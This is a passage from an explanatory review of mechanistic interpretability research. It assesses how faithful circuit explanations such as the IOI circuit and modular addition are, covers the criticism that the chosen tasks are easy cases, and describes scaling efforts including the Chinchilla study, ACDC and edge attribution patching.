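The standard account captured about a third of what these heads contributed, and getting close to 90% took several additions that a textbook diagram would leave out. When the team described the first experiment to some of the researchers who had published the best-known study of induction heads, they guessed the score roughly correctly, so they evidently already regarded the account as a simplification. The result shows that recognising a head's behaviour is much less than explaining how the head produces it. It does not undermine Nanda's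 evidence that heads with this behaviour appear in models of many sizes.

### The IOI circuit gets a lower score

Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI study, later tested its circuit with causal scrubbing on 100 sentences. For every path outside the circuit, he used activations from a sentence with the same template but random names.

The looser version of his test required only the attention heads to follow the circuit diagram and let the MLPs operate on every path, as the original study had. The average logit difference was 1.85, about 50% of the original, which corresponds to odds of about 6 to 1 for the right name. The stricter version also restricted how information travelled through the MLPs and between the heads. The logit difference was then 0.83, or 22% of the original, which corresponds to odds of a little over 2 to 1.

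The results varied widely from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the looser version and 64 in the stricter one, compared with about 30 for the intact model. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, the scrubbed model would have favoured the wrong name on about a fifth of the sentences in the looser version and over a third in the stricter one. Variengien didn't know what caused the variation, but suspected that different names activated different structures inside GPT-2 small.

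He attributed the gap between these scores and the original 87% to two differences between the tests. Resampling did more damage here than averaging, and causal scrubbing also restricts paths, whereas the original test restricted only heads. The original test therefore still let a name mover head receive correct information from an induction head along a route that isn't in the circuit diagram, which causal scrubbing prevented.

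Variengien thought the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score had led him to believe, but he did not think the result seriously called the paper's claims into question. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how the model does the task, but that many other paths matter and have no short description. He also admitted that he didn't really know how to interpret the numbers. Chan and colleagues had the same difficulty with their brackets experiment. They could tell that one score was better than another, but not whether either was good.

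The 87% supports the claim that these heads produce much of the behaviour, but the lower scores count against the explanation that they do so mainly through the connections in the diagram. Disappointing results from causal scrubbing helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability research a few months later.

### Averages and percentages

Faithfulness and causal scrubbing scores both compare averages, and two averages can match even when the individual cases don't. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 5 and 2, and the circuit's are 2 and 5. Both average 3.5, so the circuit looks perfect, although it is wrong by 3 on each sentence.

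Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the causal scrubbing work and helped the IOI team answer its peer reviewers, says the IOI circuit does not hold up well on a measure that would catch this:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\mathrm{LD}_M(x) - \mathrm{LD}_C(x)|\,\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{LD}_M(x)$ and $\mathrm{LD}_C(x)$ are the logit differences of the model and the circuit on sentence $x$. The measure takes the size of the gap on each sentence before averaging, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. One of the paper's reviewers had raised the same problem.

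Chan nonetheless considers the ordinary average the right choice for the IOI study. The researchers wanted to explain why GPT-2 small does well at the task, and some of the variation between sentences may just be noise. An explanation that had to reproduce all the noise would be long even for a network with random weights. But he adds that this depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know when a model will fail, as safety auditors mostly do, needs more than an account of its average success.

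His other objection applies to circuit studies of real language models in general. Suppose random performance on some task gives a loss of 10 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms), the model's loss is 2.1, and the part of the model that an explanation preserves has a loss of 2.6. The explanation then recovers

$$\frac{10 - 2.6}{10 - 2.1} = \frac{7.4}{7.9} \approx 93.7\%$$

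of the loss. That looks nearly complete. But a model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size might also have a loss of 2.6. In terms of probability, a loss of 2.1 means that the model typically gives the right answer about 12%, and 2.6 means about 7%. A random baseline of 10 nats is so poor that most of the percentage comes from things any half-competent model can do.

An explanation could score above 90% and still leave out the abilities most worrying for alignment, because those may appear only in the largest models and could lie entirely within the missing 6.3%. Chan's numbers are hypothetical, but they give a good reason to report what size of model would match the explained part, which a percentage alone doesn't show.

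Scores also depend on how researchers remove the rest of the model. The IOI team saw this when its first choice of average made the duplicate token heads look useless. Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that seemingly minor changes in ablation method can alter a circuit's faithfulness score considerably, so the score partly reflects the researchers' choices. In the same year, Shi and colleagues turned informal standards for circuits, such as whether a circuit preserves the behaviour and has no unnecessary parts, into statistical tests. Circuits built into a network by hand did well, while those found in trained transformers met the standards to varying degrees.

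The search method can matter more than the ablation. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used automatic methods to find IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, keeping the top 5% of connections. They scored each circuit on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model in which every component has its activation from an altered prompt. One method estimates each connection's importance from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Its circuit scored 0.07 on the kind of sentences used to find it, while the circuit from a more careful version of the same estimate scored 0.73. A researcher who had tried only the cruder method might have concluded that GPT-2 small has no compact IOI circuit.

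### When both names are repeated

Wang and colleagues had tried sentences that repeat both names, but only on the full model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried them on the circuit as well in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

The test used 200 prompts of each kind. Some added a sentence such as "Mary was happy", so that both names occurred twice. Others added two such sentences, so that "Mary" occurred three times. The table gives the average logit differences and the ratio between them, which would be 1 for a perfectly faithful circuit.

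| Prompts | Full model | IOI circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The extra mentions of "Mary" make the task much harder for the full model but hardly affect the circuit, which ends up with more than twice the model's logit difference. If the circuit followed the three-step procedure, it should have failed.

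Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the test, which replaces the activity on every route outside the circuit with an average. In the original sentences only "John" is repeated, so the circuit keeps only one route from a word into the duplicate token heads, the one from the second "John". When "Mary" is also repeated, the test blocks the information about that repetition. The later heads receive a signal to avoid "John" but none to avoid "Mary", so they correctly pick "Mary".

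The attention patterns fit this account. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about evenly between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it attends mostly to "John". The circuit therefore does better than the model because the test blocks interference from the second repeated name. The problem doesn't show up on the original sentences because they repeat only one name.

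The team then looked for circuits that would match the full model on the new prompts. All 26 heads from the original circuit reappeared in their usual roles, and no new heads were needed. The original circuit has 110 connections. Adding 10 for the second "Mary" brought the ratio to 0.77, and adding 20 for the prompts with three mentions brought it to 0.78. The added connections give the inhibition heads information about both repeated names.

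The order of the names affects which one the model suppresses. The full model's average logit difference was 2.83 when "Mary" came first in the sentence, but only 1.20 when "John" did. Previous token head 2.2 attends about twice as strongly to whichever name appears first, and the team suggests that it helps select between the two. This is only a partial explanation, and they leave the rest to future work.

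This result is better for the circuit than it looks from the ratios. The heads that Wang and colleagues identified also matter on sentences that weren't used to find them. But the short description of those heads, that they find the repeated name and remove it, does not hold on the new sentences. Researchers could discover this problem only by running the circuit on sentences where the model's behavior differed from the description.

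### Whether one task has one circuit

A broader comparison by Rai and colleagues was less favourable. They searched automatically for circuits in three models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, using several versions of each of four tasks. For IOI, they changed the order of the names, used the passive voice, added a third person or an extra sentence, or replaced the names with labels such as "Person X" and "Person Y". They then took a circuit found on one version, tested it on another, and compared its performance with that of the circuit found on the second version. They counted any shortfall larger than the expected sampling noise as a failure.

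Of 136 pairs of versions, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one direction and 7 in neither. Of the 21 IOI pairs, 3 transferred in both directions, 14 in only one and 4 in neither. None of the seven IOI pairs on GPT-2 small transferred in both directions.

Replacing names with letters was the most disruptive change. In all three models, circuits found on names failed on letters, and vice versa. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On names, the letter circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. The two circuits shared 30% of their combined connections, which is far more than random sets of connections share (2.6%) but clearly less than circuits found on two halves of the same data (58%).

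Some of these failures are only partial, since a circuit that scores 0.56 still reproduces more than half of the behaviour. The search for circuits may also account for some failures. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on sentences that mention the subject first did better on four of the other six IOI versions than the circuits found on those versions. On prompts with an extra sentence, for example, it scored 0.89, while the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.56. Because the search can miss a much better circuit, a failed transfer does not necessarily mean that the model has changed its method.

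The prompts with an extra sentence can also be roughly compared with those in the earlier study, since they mainly add a second mention of "Mary". The ordinary IOI circuit transferred well to them, scoring 0.61 against 0.56 for their own circuit, but their circuit did not transfer to the ordinary IOI prompts. This fits Nainani and colleagues' finding that the original components are still used when the prompt changes in this way.

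Another experiment raises a more basic doubt about faithfulness. Rai and colleagues mixed IOI prompts in equal numbers with a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence, and searched for a single circuit. In GPT-2 small, the sequence circuit had scored −0.47 on IOI, worse than the baseline, and the IOI circuit had scored only 0.24 on sequences. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.63 on both. About 39% of its connections came only from the IOI circuit, 32% only from the sequence circuit, and 27% from both.

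The researchers knew there were two tasks because they had mixed them. But if GPT-2 small used one method for some IOI sentences and another for others, an ordinary search would blend the two methods in the same way and still get a good score. With the cruder gradient method, the effect did not appear in two of nine pairs of tasks.

To look for hidden mixtures, the researchers grouped examples by which connections mattered most and searched for a circuit in each group. This separated different tasks cleanly, and mostly separated the two versions in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. On the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones, so the method is more useful for deciding where to look than for determining how many mechanisms there are.

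Several different circuits may also explain the same examples equally well. Rai and colleagues cite 2026 work by Chen and colleagues showing that multiple circuits with little overlap can support the same task, and work from the same year by Franco and colleagues that finds multiple circuits for IOI. If this is common, a paper that presents "the circuit" for a task has presented only one of several, and readers can't tell from a good faithfulness score whether another would have led to a different explanation. This could be a serious problem for someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour by disabling its circuit, because the others might still produce it.

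### Modular addition, by rotation and otherwise

The explanation of modular addition has held up much better. Chan tested it with his own version of causal scrubbing and found that it did quite well, though he gave no figure. Other researchers have used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles on small networks. So the method doesn't always produce low scores, but the networks that do well on it are mostly tiny and trained on a single task, which leaves fewer unexplained paths to disturb.

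But a network can do modular addition in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks learn a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza. It begins, like rotation, by placing the numbers on dials. The rotation algorithm then multiplies sines and cosines to add the two angles. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two positions instead. If $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the angles of the two inputs, the midpoint is

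$$\cos\tfrac{\theta-\phi}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{\theta+\phi}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\theta+\phi}{2}\Big)$$

The part in brackets depends only on the sum, so pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the dial. On the $k = 14$ dial, 100 and 50 sit at 140.2° and 70.1°, and their midpoint is at 105.1°. The numbers 90 and 60, which also add up to 150, sit at 54.2° and 156.1°, and their midpoint is also at 105.1°. A network can therefore compute the answer from the line the midpoint falls on.

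The factor in front makes this method less reliable on some inputs. The first midpoint is 0.82 of the way from the centre to the edge, and the second is 0.63. If two numbers are almost opposite each other on a dial, their midpoint is near the centre and that dial gives little information about their sum, so other frequencies have to make up for it. The rotation algorithm doesn't have this weakness, because its logits depend only on how far each candidate is from the right answer.

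The Pizza algorithm appeared in networks with fixed, equal attention to both numbers. These networks can't use attention to multiply sines and cosines the way Nanda and colleagues described. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn rotation. Both kinds of network represent numbers as waves at a few frequencies, so finding those waves is not enough to tell which algorithm a network uses.

It is fair to say that people understand how the network Nanda and colleagues analysed does addition. They can follow the procedure by hand, replace most of the neurons with formulas and get nearly the same outputs on every possible input. That understanding may not apply to another network, even one that does the same task with perfect accuracy.

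Researchers have a more limited understanding of IOI. They know a set of heads that strongly influence which name GPT-2 small prefers, know roughly what several of those heads do, and can predict the effects of some interventions. But they can't describe most of the other paths that contribute, or rely on the three-step procedure when the wording changes. What they know may be enough to steer the choice between two names, but an auditor who had to rule out an unwanted influence on that choice would need to know about the paths nobody has described.

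## Were the tasks chosen because they were easy?

The gaps in the IOI explanation are more worrying because the team had picked the task partly for being easy to explain. Critics of the small-circuit program, and some people inside it, argue that its successes come from a biased sample:

1. Researchers picked tasks that were crisp and algorithmic, meaning that a short list of definite steps would solve them.
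2. Such behaviour is easier to explain than most of what a language model does.
3. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about typical behaviour, or about deception.

### Under the streetlight

In a post that accompanied their paper, the IOI researchers acknowledged that they had looked for a task they expected to succeed on. They called this approach "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about the man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. They thought IOI was probably unrepresentative of how hard interpretability is in general, and of the behaviours people might want to understand.

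The researchers had practical reasons for choosing the task. A task that needs discrete steps seemed likely to produce a circuit with discrete parts, and they hoped that a single circuit would account for most of the model's behavior on it. The sentences were also easy to generate, which made the results of activation patching easier to interpret. The researchers ended by asking readers to suggest more algorithmic tasks that GPT-2 small could do.

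Modular addition was easier still, and Nanda has described studying models trained on such synthetic tasks as interpretability "on easy mode". The copy suppression study is a partial exception because it started from an attention head instead of a task.

The IOI team's choice of task suited its goal. In 2022 people doubted whether anyone could trace a natural behaviour of a real language model from input to output, and the team wanted evidence that it could be done. One success is enough for that, however the researchers chose the task. But one success is a poor guide to how often later attempts will succeed, which someone planning to audit a large model needs to know.

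The selection bias also does little to weaken the program's unexpected findings. The team found backup heads and negative heads without looking for them, in a task chosen for its tidiness, and messier behaviour probably involves at least as many complications. The bias therefore weakens the program's encouraging results much more than its discouraging ones.

### "Is" or "was"

The IOI researchers suspected that most language model behaviour comes from huge numbers of heuristics, rough rules that are right often enough to be useful, spread over many components. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague at Redwood, studied how models with two to four layers predict whether "is" or "was" comes next, a behaviour that seems to work this way.

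He never published the study. This account relies on what he told his colleague Buck Shlegeris from memory on the Redwood Research podcast, and he said he had forgotten many of the details.

Shlegeris describes the choice of behaviour as semi-random. Predicting whether "is" or "was" comes next accounts for a relatively large part of a small model's loss, and nobody picked this task for being easy to explain. Almost any hint of tense in the preceding text could help the model.

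Greenblatt tried to rewrite the model's preference as a sum of simpler effects. In simplified notation, with $w_i$ standing for the preceding words, the sum looks like this:

$$\text{preference for “is”} = \sum_i f(w_i) + \sum_{i,j} g(w_i, w_j) + \sum_{i,j,k} h(w_i, w_j, w_k) + \cdots$$

The first term covers what each word contributes by itself, the second adds corrections for pairs of words, and so on. For example, "yesterday" might favour "was", while a pair term reduces that effect if "today" also appears. The number of possible terms grows very quickly, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs and 125 trillion triples. Greenblatt got further with custom models designed to make the sum easier to compute, but he still spent a lot of time reducing the computation to a manageable amount.

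He remembers finding many small effects. A capital letter changed how much attention a word received. Some terms subtracted from others, further terms adjusted the result, and the MLPs added contributions that he couldn't summarise. He found no clear way to write all this down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

Greenblatt concluded that researchers choose both easy behaviours and ways of dividing up a model that highlight whichever parts are easy to understand. When changing a mechanism changes the behaviour, the experiment shows only that the mechanism contributes, but the researcher may announce that it is how the model produces the behaviour. Unless the researcher measures how much of the effect the mechanism accounts for, a long tail of other mechanisms can go unnoticed. The IOI team measured this and said its explanation was incomplete.

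This is suggestive evidence at best, because nobody outside Redwood can check it and the models were very small. Greenblatt thinks larger models improve the situation in some ways but mostly don't. He also says he did many "kind of dumb" things and may have been working at the wrong level of abstraction, in which case someone else might find a shorter description. Shlegeris admits that he and Greenblatt were more willing to be disappointed than most interpretability researchers.

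### Arithmetic by many small rules

Better-documented evidence comes from arithmetic, which looks like an ideal task for a circuit study. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =".

Their main example was Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Activation patching produced a simple-looking circuit in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, and later MLPs produce the answer. Its faithfulness averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A study that stopped there would have reported an excellent circuit without explaining how the model does the arithmetic.

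The team then examined single neurons in the later MLPs. About 200 neurons in each layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. Many of them responded to simple numerical patterns. One activated when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to only one of the two inputs and often passed information to later layers.

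Several neurons can together produce an answer that none of them computes alone. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results from 140 to 165, and a third boosts results ending in 8. Only 158, the right answer to 226 − 68, gets a boost from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics and conclude that it accounts for most of the models' accuracy on arithmetic.

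Arithmetic is among the most clearly defined tasks, and children learn short procedures for it, but these models evidently didn't use one. A clearly defined task therefore doesn't guarantee a simple mechanism, and the rotation algorithm in a network trained only on modular addition is a poor guide even to how a general language model adds. The mechanisms may overlap somewhat, since Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that models use wave-like features for addition. But they had given those models extra training on arithmetic, and Nikankin and colleagues consider such features only part of a more complex mechanism.

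Still, people can make sense of much of this bag of heuristics. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one recognisable type of rule. The matches could be loose, since the prompts that activated a neuron most had to overlap by only a little over 60% with the prompts that fitted the rule. But this is much more order than Greenblatt remembers finding. One reason may be that arithmetic has simple inputs. The researchers could plot a neuron's activity on a grid with one number along each side, and nobody can do that for all the text that might come before "is" or "was". So crisp tasks do make a researcher's work easier, even when the model solves them with many separate heuristics.

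### Casper's objection and his two challenges

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made the most sustained case against toy problems in his Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a series of posts from early 2023. He thought the hard part of explaining a network was coming up with a good hypothesis about what it computes. Toy tasks remove this difficulty because people already know how to solve them, but engineers use neural networks for problems that nobody can write a program for. He expected serious failures of advanced AI to involve mechanisms that are much harder to guess.

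This criticism fits IOI better than modular addition. The obvious way to add modulo 113 is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used rotations instead, which they had to work out from the weights.

Casper also complained that researchers did not explain how they had picked their tasks, so their results could amount to p-hacking, or reporting only the attempts that worked. The IOI team, however, had explained its choice. Casper's broader warning was that searching for a subnetwork that does some task can create the ability the search was meant to find. Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that they could get a network to perform a task by deleting connections, without training the weights.

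Casper objected that exploratory work took up most of the field's effort and had produced few competitive tools for engineers. He didn't want it to stop, though, and said in a May 2023 interview on AXRP that he would never argue that basic discoveries about networks are useless.

To test interpretability on problems that the researchers had not chosen, Casper trained two small networks on secret labelling rules and challenged people to work out the rules and how the networks implemented them. Stefan Heimersheim, who had co-written the docstring study, and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges, spending about 24 hours on the main solution to each.

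The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. The secret rule compared each image with a particular picture of a "1". Images very like it or very unlike it went into one class, and everything in between went into the other. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) examined the network's layer of 200 neurons and identified 48 that detected similarity to the picture, 31 that detected similarity to its negative, and 121 that did nothing useful. When they made the swaps that causal scrubbing allows, 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

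In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called this a clear win. He had revealed the picture as a hint, and one person used it to find the rule without looking inside the network. But the hint did not show how the network applied the rule.

The second network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 into two classes. Its rule was an arbitrary patchwork of inequalities with a repeating term added. According to Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's second *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* post, the network had in effect learned two maps of the possible pairs, and assigned a pair to class 1 when the pair scored high enough on both. The network still labelled 94.1% of pairs correctly after causal scrubbing, down from 98.6%.

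They could not recover the rule and argued that nobody could, because the network had never learned it. The network had memorised the shapes the rule produced and filled in the gaps from nearby examples. Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He argued that if networks often interpolate like this, researchers should not expect to find neat procedures like the one for modular addition.

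Heimersheim and Hobbhahn replied that they had wanted to know what the network did, and had mostly found out. That is the right goal for safety, because an auditor needs to predict the model and doesn't particularly need to know the rule behind its training data. Failing to find the rule matters more to people who hope to learn new things about the world by studying a network's internals.

*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* (2023), written a few months later by another researcher, argues that the same network does contain a coherent algorithm. If each pair of numbers is a cell in a grid, the network classifies each row by combining a few basic patterns, such as assigning the right-hand part of the row to one class. Four of the 1,024 MLP neurons, picked by hand, were enough to match 98.7% of the network's outputs.

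The two explanations also differ on attention. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn replaced each head's attention pattern with its average, found that 92.9% of the outputs stayed the same, and concluded that attention did nothing interesting. The later analysis averaged the patterns of only six of the eight heads, which raised the figure to 98.9%. The good causal scrubbing score can't settle this difference, because the test covered only the steps after the attention layer.

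The researcher who proposed the row algorithm was not certain of it either. They checked it by setting the weights of a new transformer by hand to reproduce the labels, but that shows only that a similar algorithm could work. Casper found both explanations impressive and noted how different they were. With the first challenge, the same researcher had read one paragraph of the solution and felt sure it was correct. The first network's rule was simple enough to recognise, an advantage researchers give themselves when they choose a clearly defined task.

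Casper admitted that his own challenges were "completely toy" and said future ones should not be. A reader of his review objected that toy problems take few resources, let researchers isolate one difficulty at a time, and let them try methods that aren't ready for harder problems. The IOI team's experience supports this objection. The team had written its sentences itself, so it could diagnose its mistaken choice of averages. These are good reasons to start with toy problems but weaker reasons to stay with them, because a method that works on them still has to be tested on harder ones.

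### Networks with a few hundred parameters

Researchers also haven't finished the easy cases, which weakens the case for starting with them. *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group working on the theory of alignment, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, compared with about 124 million in GPT-2 small. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC failed to understand the next one it worked on seriously, which has 432.

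Both of these networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the number the network has just read, $h_t$ holds the current values of the hidden neurons, the $W$s are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Another matrix turns the final hidden values into a logit for each position.

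With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect network for this case by hand. After the network reads both numbers, one of its two neurons holds $\max(0, x_1 - x_0)$ and the other holds $\max(0, x_0 - x_1)$. For the list 3, 5 these values are 2 and 0, and the output weights turn them into a logit of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network picks the 3.

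A trained network with 10 parameters works in much the same way, but its weights are slightly off. For some inputs, two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in $2^{11}$. ARC calculated from this that the network should make a mistake on about one in $2\pi \times 2^{11} \approx 13{,}000$ lists, very close to the error rate ARC measured.

That calculation is an example of what ARC means by an explanation, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights. For most of the larger networks, ARC would consider it a breakthrough if such an estimate were as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. ARC's standard for full understanding is higher. Explanations are poor if they rely on many unexplained coincidences in the weights, so ARC measures these coincidences in bits and requires no more bits than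 training needed to select the network. The count for the 10-parameter network is about 40 bits, which ARC considers plausible.

| Numbers in list | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy of trained network | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built network | Does ARC understand the trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | over 99.99% | 100% | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | more or less |
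| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (22 hidden neurons) | no |

In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons do. Some help track the largest number so far, and others help track what the largest would be without one of the recent numbers. ARC extended this idea to build a network by hand that outperforms the trained one. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to the parts of its own design, so knowing a good algorithm for the task was not enough to explain the trained network.

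Most circuit studies aim for much less than full understanding, and finding five neurons with clear roles might have been enough for a respectable paper. But ARC points out that large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks too, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model completely should first be able to explain the AlgZoo networks. ARC mentions modular addition as earlier work that aimed at full understanding, but it doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding them, so by that standard researchers have not finished the easy cases.

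Some work on small transformers is more encouraging. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) describes rewriting them as readable programs in a language designed to mirror how transformers compute. Casper had suggested in 2023 that translating networks into programs could be extremely valuable. The paper applies the method to transformers that were trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks and can handle longer inputs than those in their training data. A network that had only memorised its training data would usually fail on longer inputs, so this requirement probably favours networks that contain a compact algorithm.

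ARC has meanwhile turned to untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports more accurate estimates than sampling gives for the average output of wide networks with random weights. ARC has also launched a contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to improve on those estimates, and promises at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest page describes doing the same for trained networks as the ultimate goal and as "remarkably hard". The random networks have not learned any behaviour, so the winning methods will still need to be tested on trained ones.

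## Did circuit analysis scale to larger models?

By 2023, well before ARC published its results on tiny networks, some circuit researchers had moved on to models with billions of parameters.

"Scaling" can mean three things. The same methods may give sensible results on a bigger model. A bigger model may use the same circuit as a small one, so that findings from the small model carry over. Or the methods may explain something that only bigger models can do. The third matters most for alignment, because GPT-2 small can't do most of the things alignment researchers worry about, such as deceiving an overseer.

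### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. It has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs, compared with 144 heads and 12 MLPs in GPT-2 small.

The team studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice exam questions with options labelled A to D. The 70-billion-parameter model got 68% right, while a 7-billion-parameter version got 26%, about what guessing would give. The smaller version did a little better (32%) when the team scored it on the text of the answer instead of the letter. On made-up questions that only asked which option matched a given word, only the 70-billion-parameter model beat chance. So the smaller models seemed unable to connect an answer to its letter. The team studied only how Chinchilla makes this connection,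 not how it determines which answer is correct.

Because the final residual stream is a sum, the researchers could compute every component's direct contribution to the letters' logits without a separate run for each. Just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. They then ran the model on one question and patched in these components' outputs from a question with a different answer. This recovered most of the model's performance on the second question.

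The most interesting of the 45 were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output. Earlier heads appear to pass them information from that option's text, but the team had only preliminary evidence for this part of the circuit.

The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects once later components could respond, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. Several heads attended mostly to one fixed letter, and most of the MLPs strongly favoured one or two letters, so Chinchilla's apparently general skill depends partly on components that are specific to particular letters.

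The team had trouble explaining what information the correct letter heads use to find the right option. They could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting the heads' performance. They guessed that these dimensions encode an option's place in the list, so that the query might represent "second item" and match the key at B.

They tested this by altering the prompts. Changing the punctuation between the options made no significant difference. But when random letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, which suggests that the heads tracked more than an option's place in the list. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

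The heads evidently use both list position and the particular letters. Lieberum and colleagues wrote short pseudocode to describe the heads, but warned that names in it such as "item number" were only approximately right. They thought such descriptions might be enough for a rough account of a circuit, but that a more detailed one would probably require working with the linear algebra itself.

The study shows that methods developed on GPT-2 small can find important components in a very large model. But the explanation of those components, like the one for IOI, worked much better on the original prompts than on altered ones.

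The study by Lieberum and colleagues is weaker evidence about abilities that only large models have. They suspected that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, not because the task is hard. Later models support this. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) gave simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects to Qwen-2.5, a model with half a billion parameters, and it answered them all correctly.

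### Pruning connections one at a time

The Chinchilla team complained that finding circuits by hand was very labour-intensive. A few months earlier, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, had automated the most repetitive part with an algorithm called ACDC. A researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and the kind of component to study. For every prompt there is also a corrupted version that lacks the clue to the right answer. ACDC then works through the model from output to input:

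1. Take one connection into the current component and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how much further this moves the model's predictions from the original ones.
3. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Do the same for the component's other incoming connections, then move to an earlier component that is still in the circuit.

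The distance between predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of it so far, and $H_{\text{new}}$ is $H$ without the connection, ACDC deletes the connection when

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

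On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the published circuit.

ACDC did less well on IOI, where it tended to miss the negative name mover heads because searching for components that keep the logit difference high discards them. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. The results also depended heavily on the values used to replace activations. On two tiny transformers built to carry out known programs, ACDC did poorly with values from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. In a real language model, nobody knows the right circuit in advance, so it is hard to tell which settings to trust.

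### Estimating the effect of every connection at once

ACDC reruns the model for each connection it tests, and the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 2,235,025 according to *IBCircuit* (2026), which is 69 times as many for about 12 times the parameters. Counted the same way, Chinchilla has about 40 million.

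To avoid these separate runs, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, adapted a technique that Nanda had proposed. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates what patching would do by multiplying the gradient of the model's score on the task by the difference between the corrupted and clean activations:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

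Here $L$ is the score, such as the logit difference, and $e$ is what the connection carries. If $e$ were a single number, 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient were −0.4, patching should change the logit difference by about 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2.

One backward pass, the method used to compute gradients in training, gives the gradients for all the connections at once. EAP therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many connections the model has.

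Suppose one forward pass through GPT-2 XL takes a tenth of a second and a backward pass takes twice as long. Patching every connection separately for one pair of prompts would then take about 62 hours, while edge attribution patching (EAP) would take 0.4 seconds.

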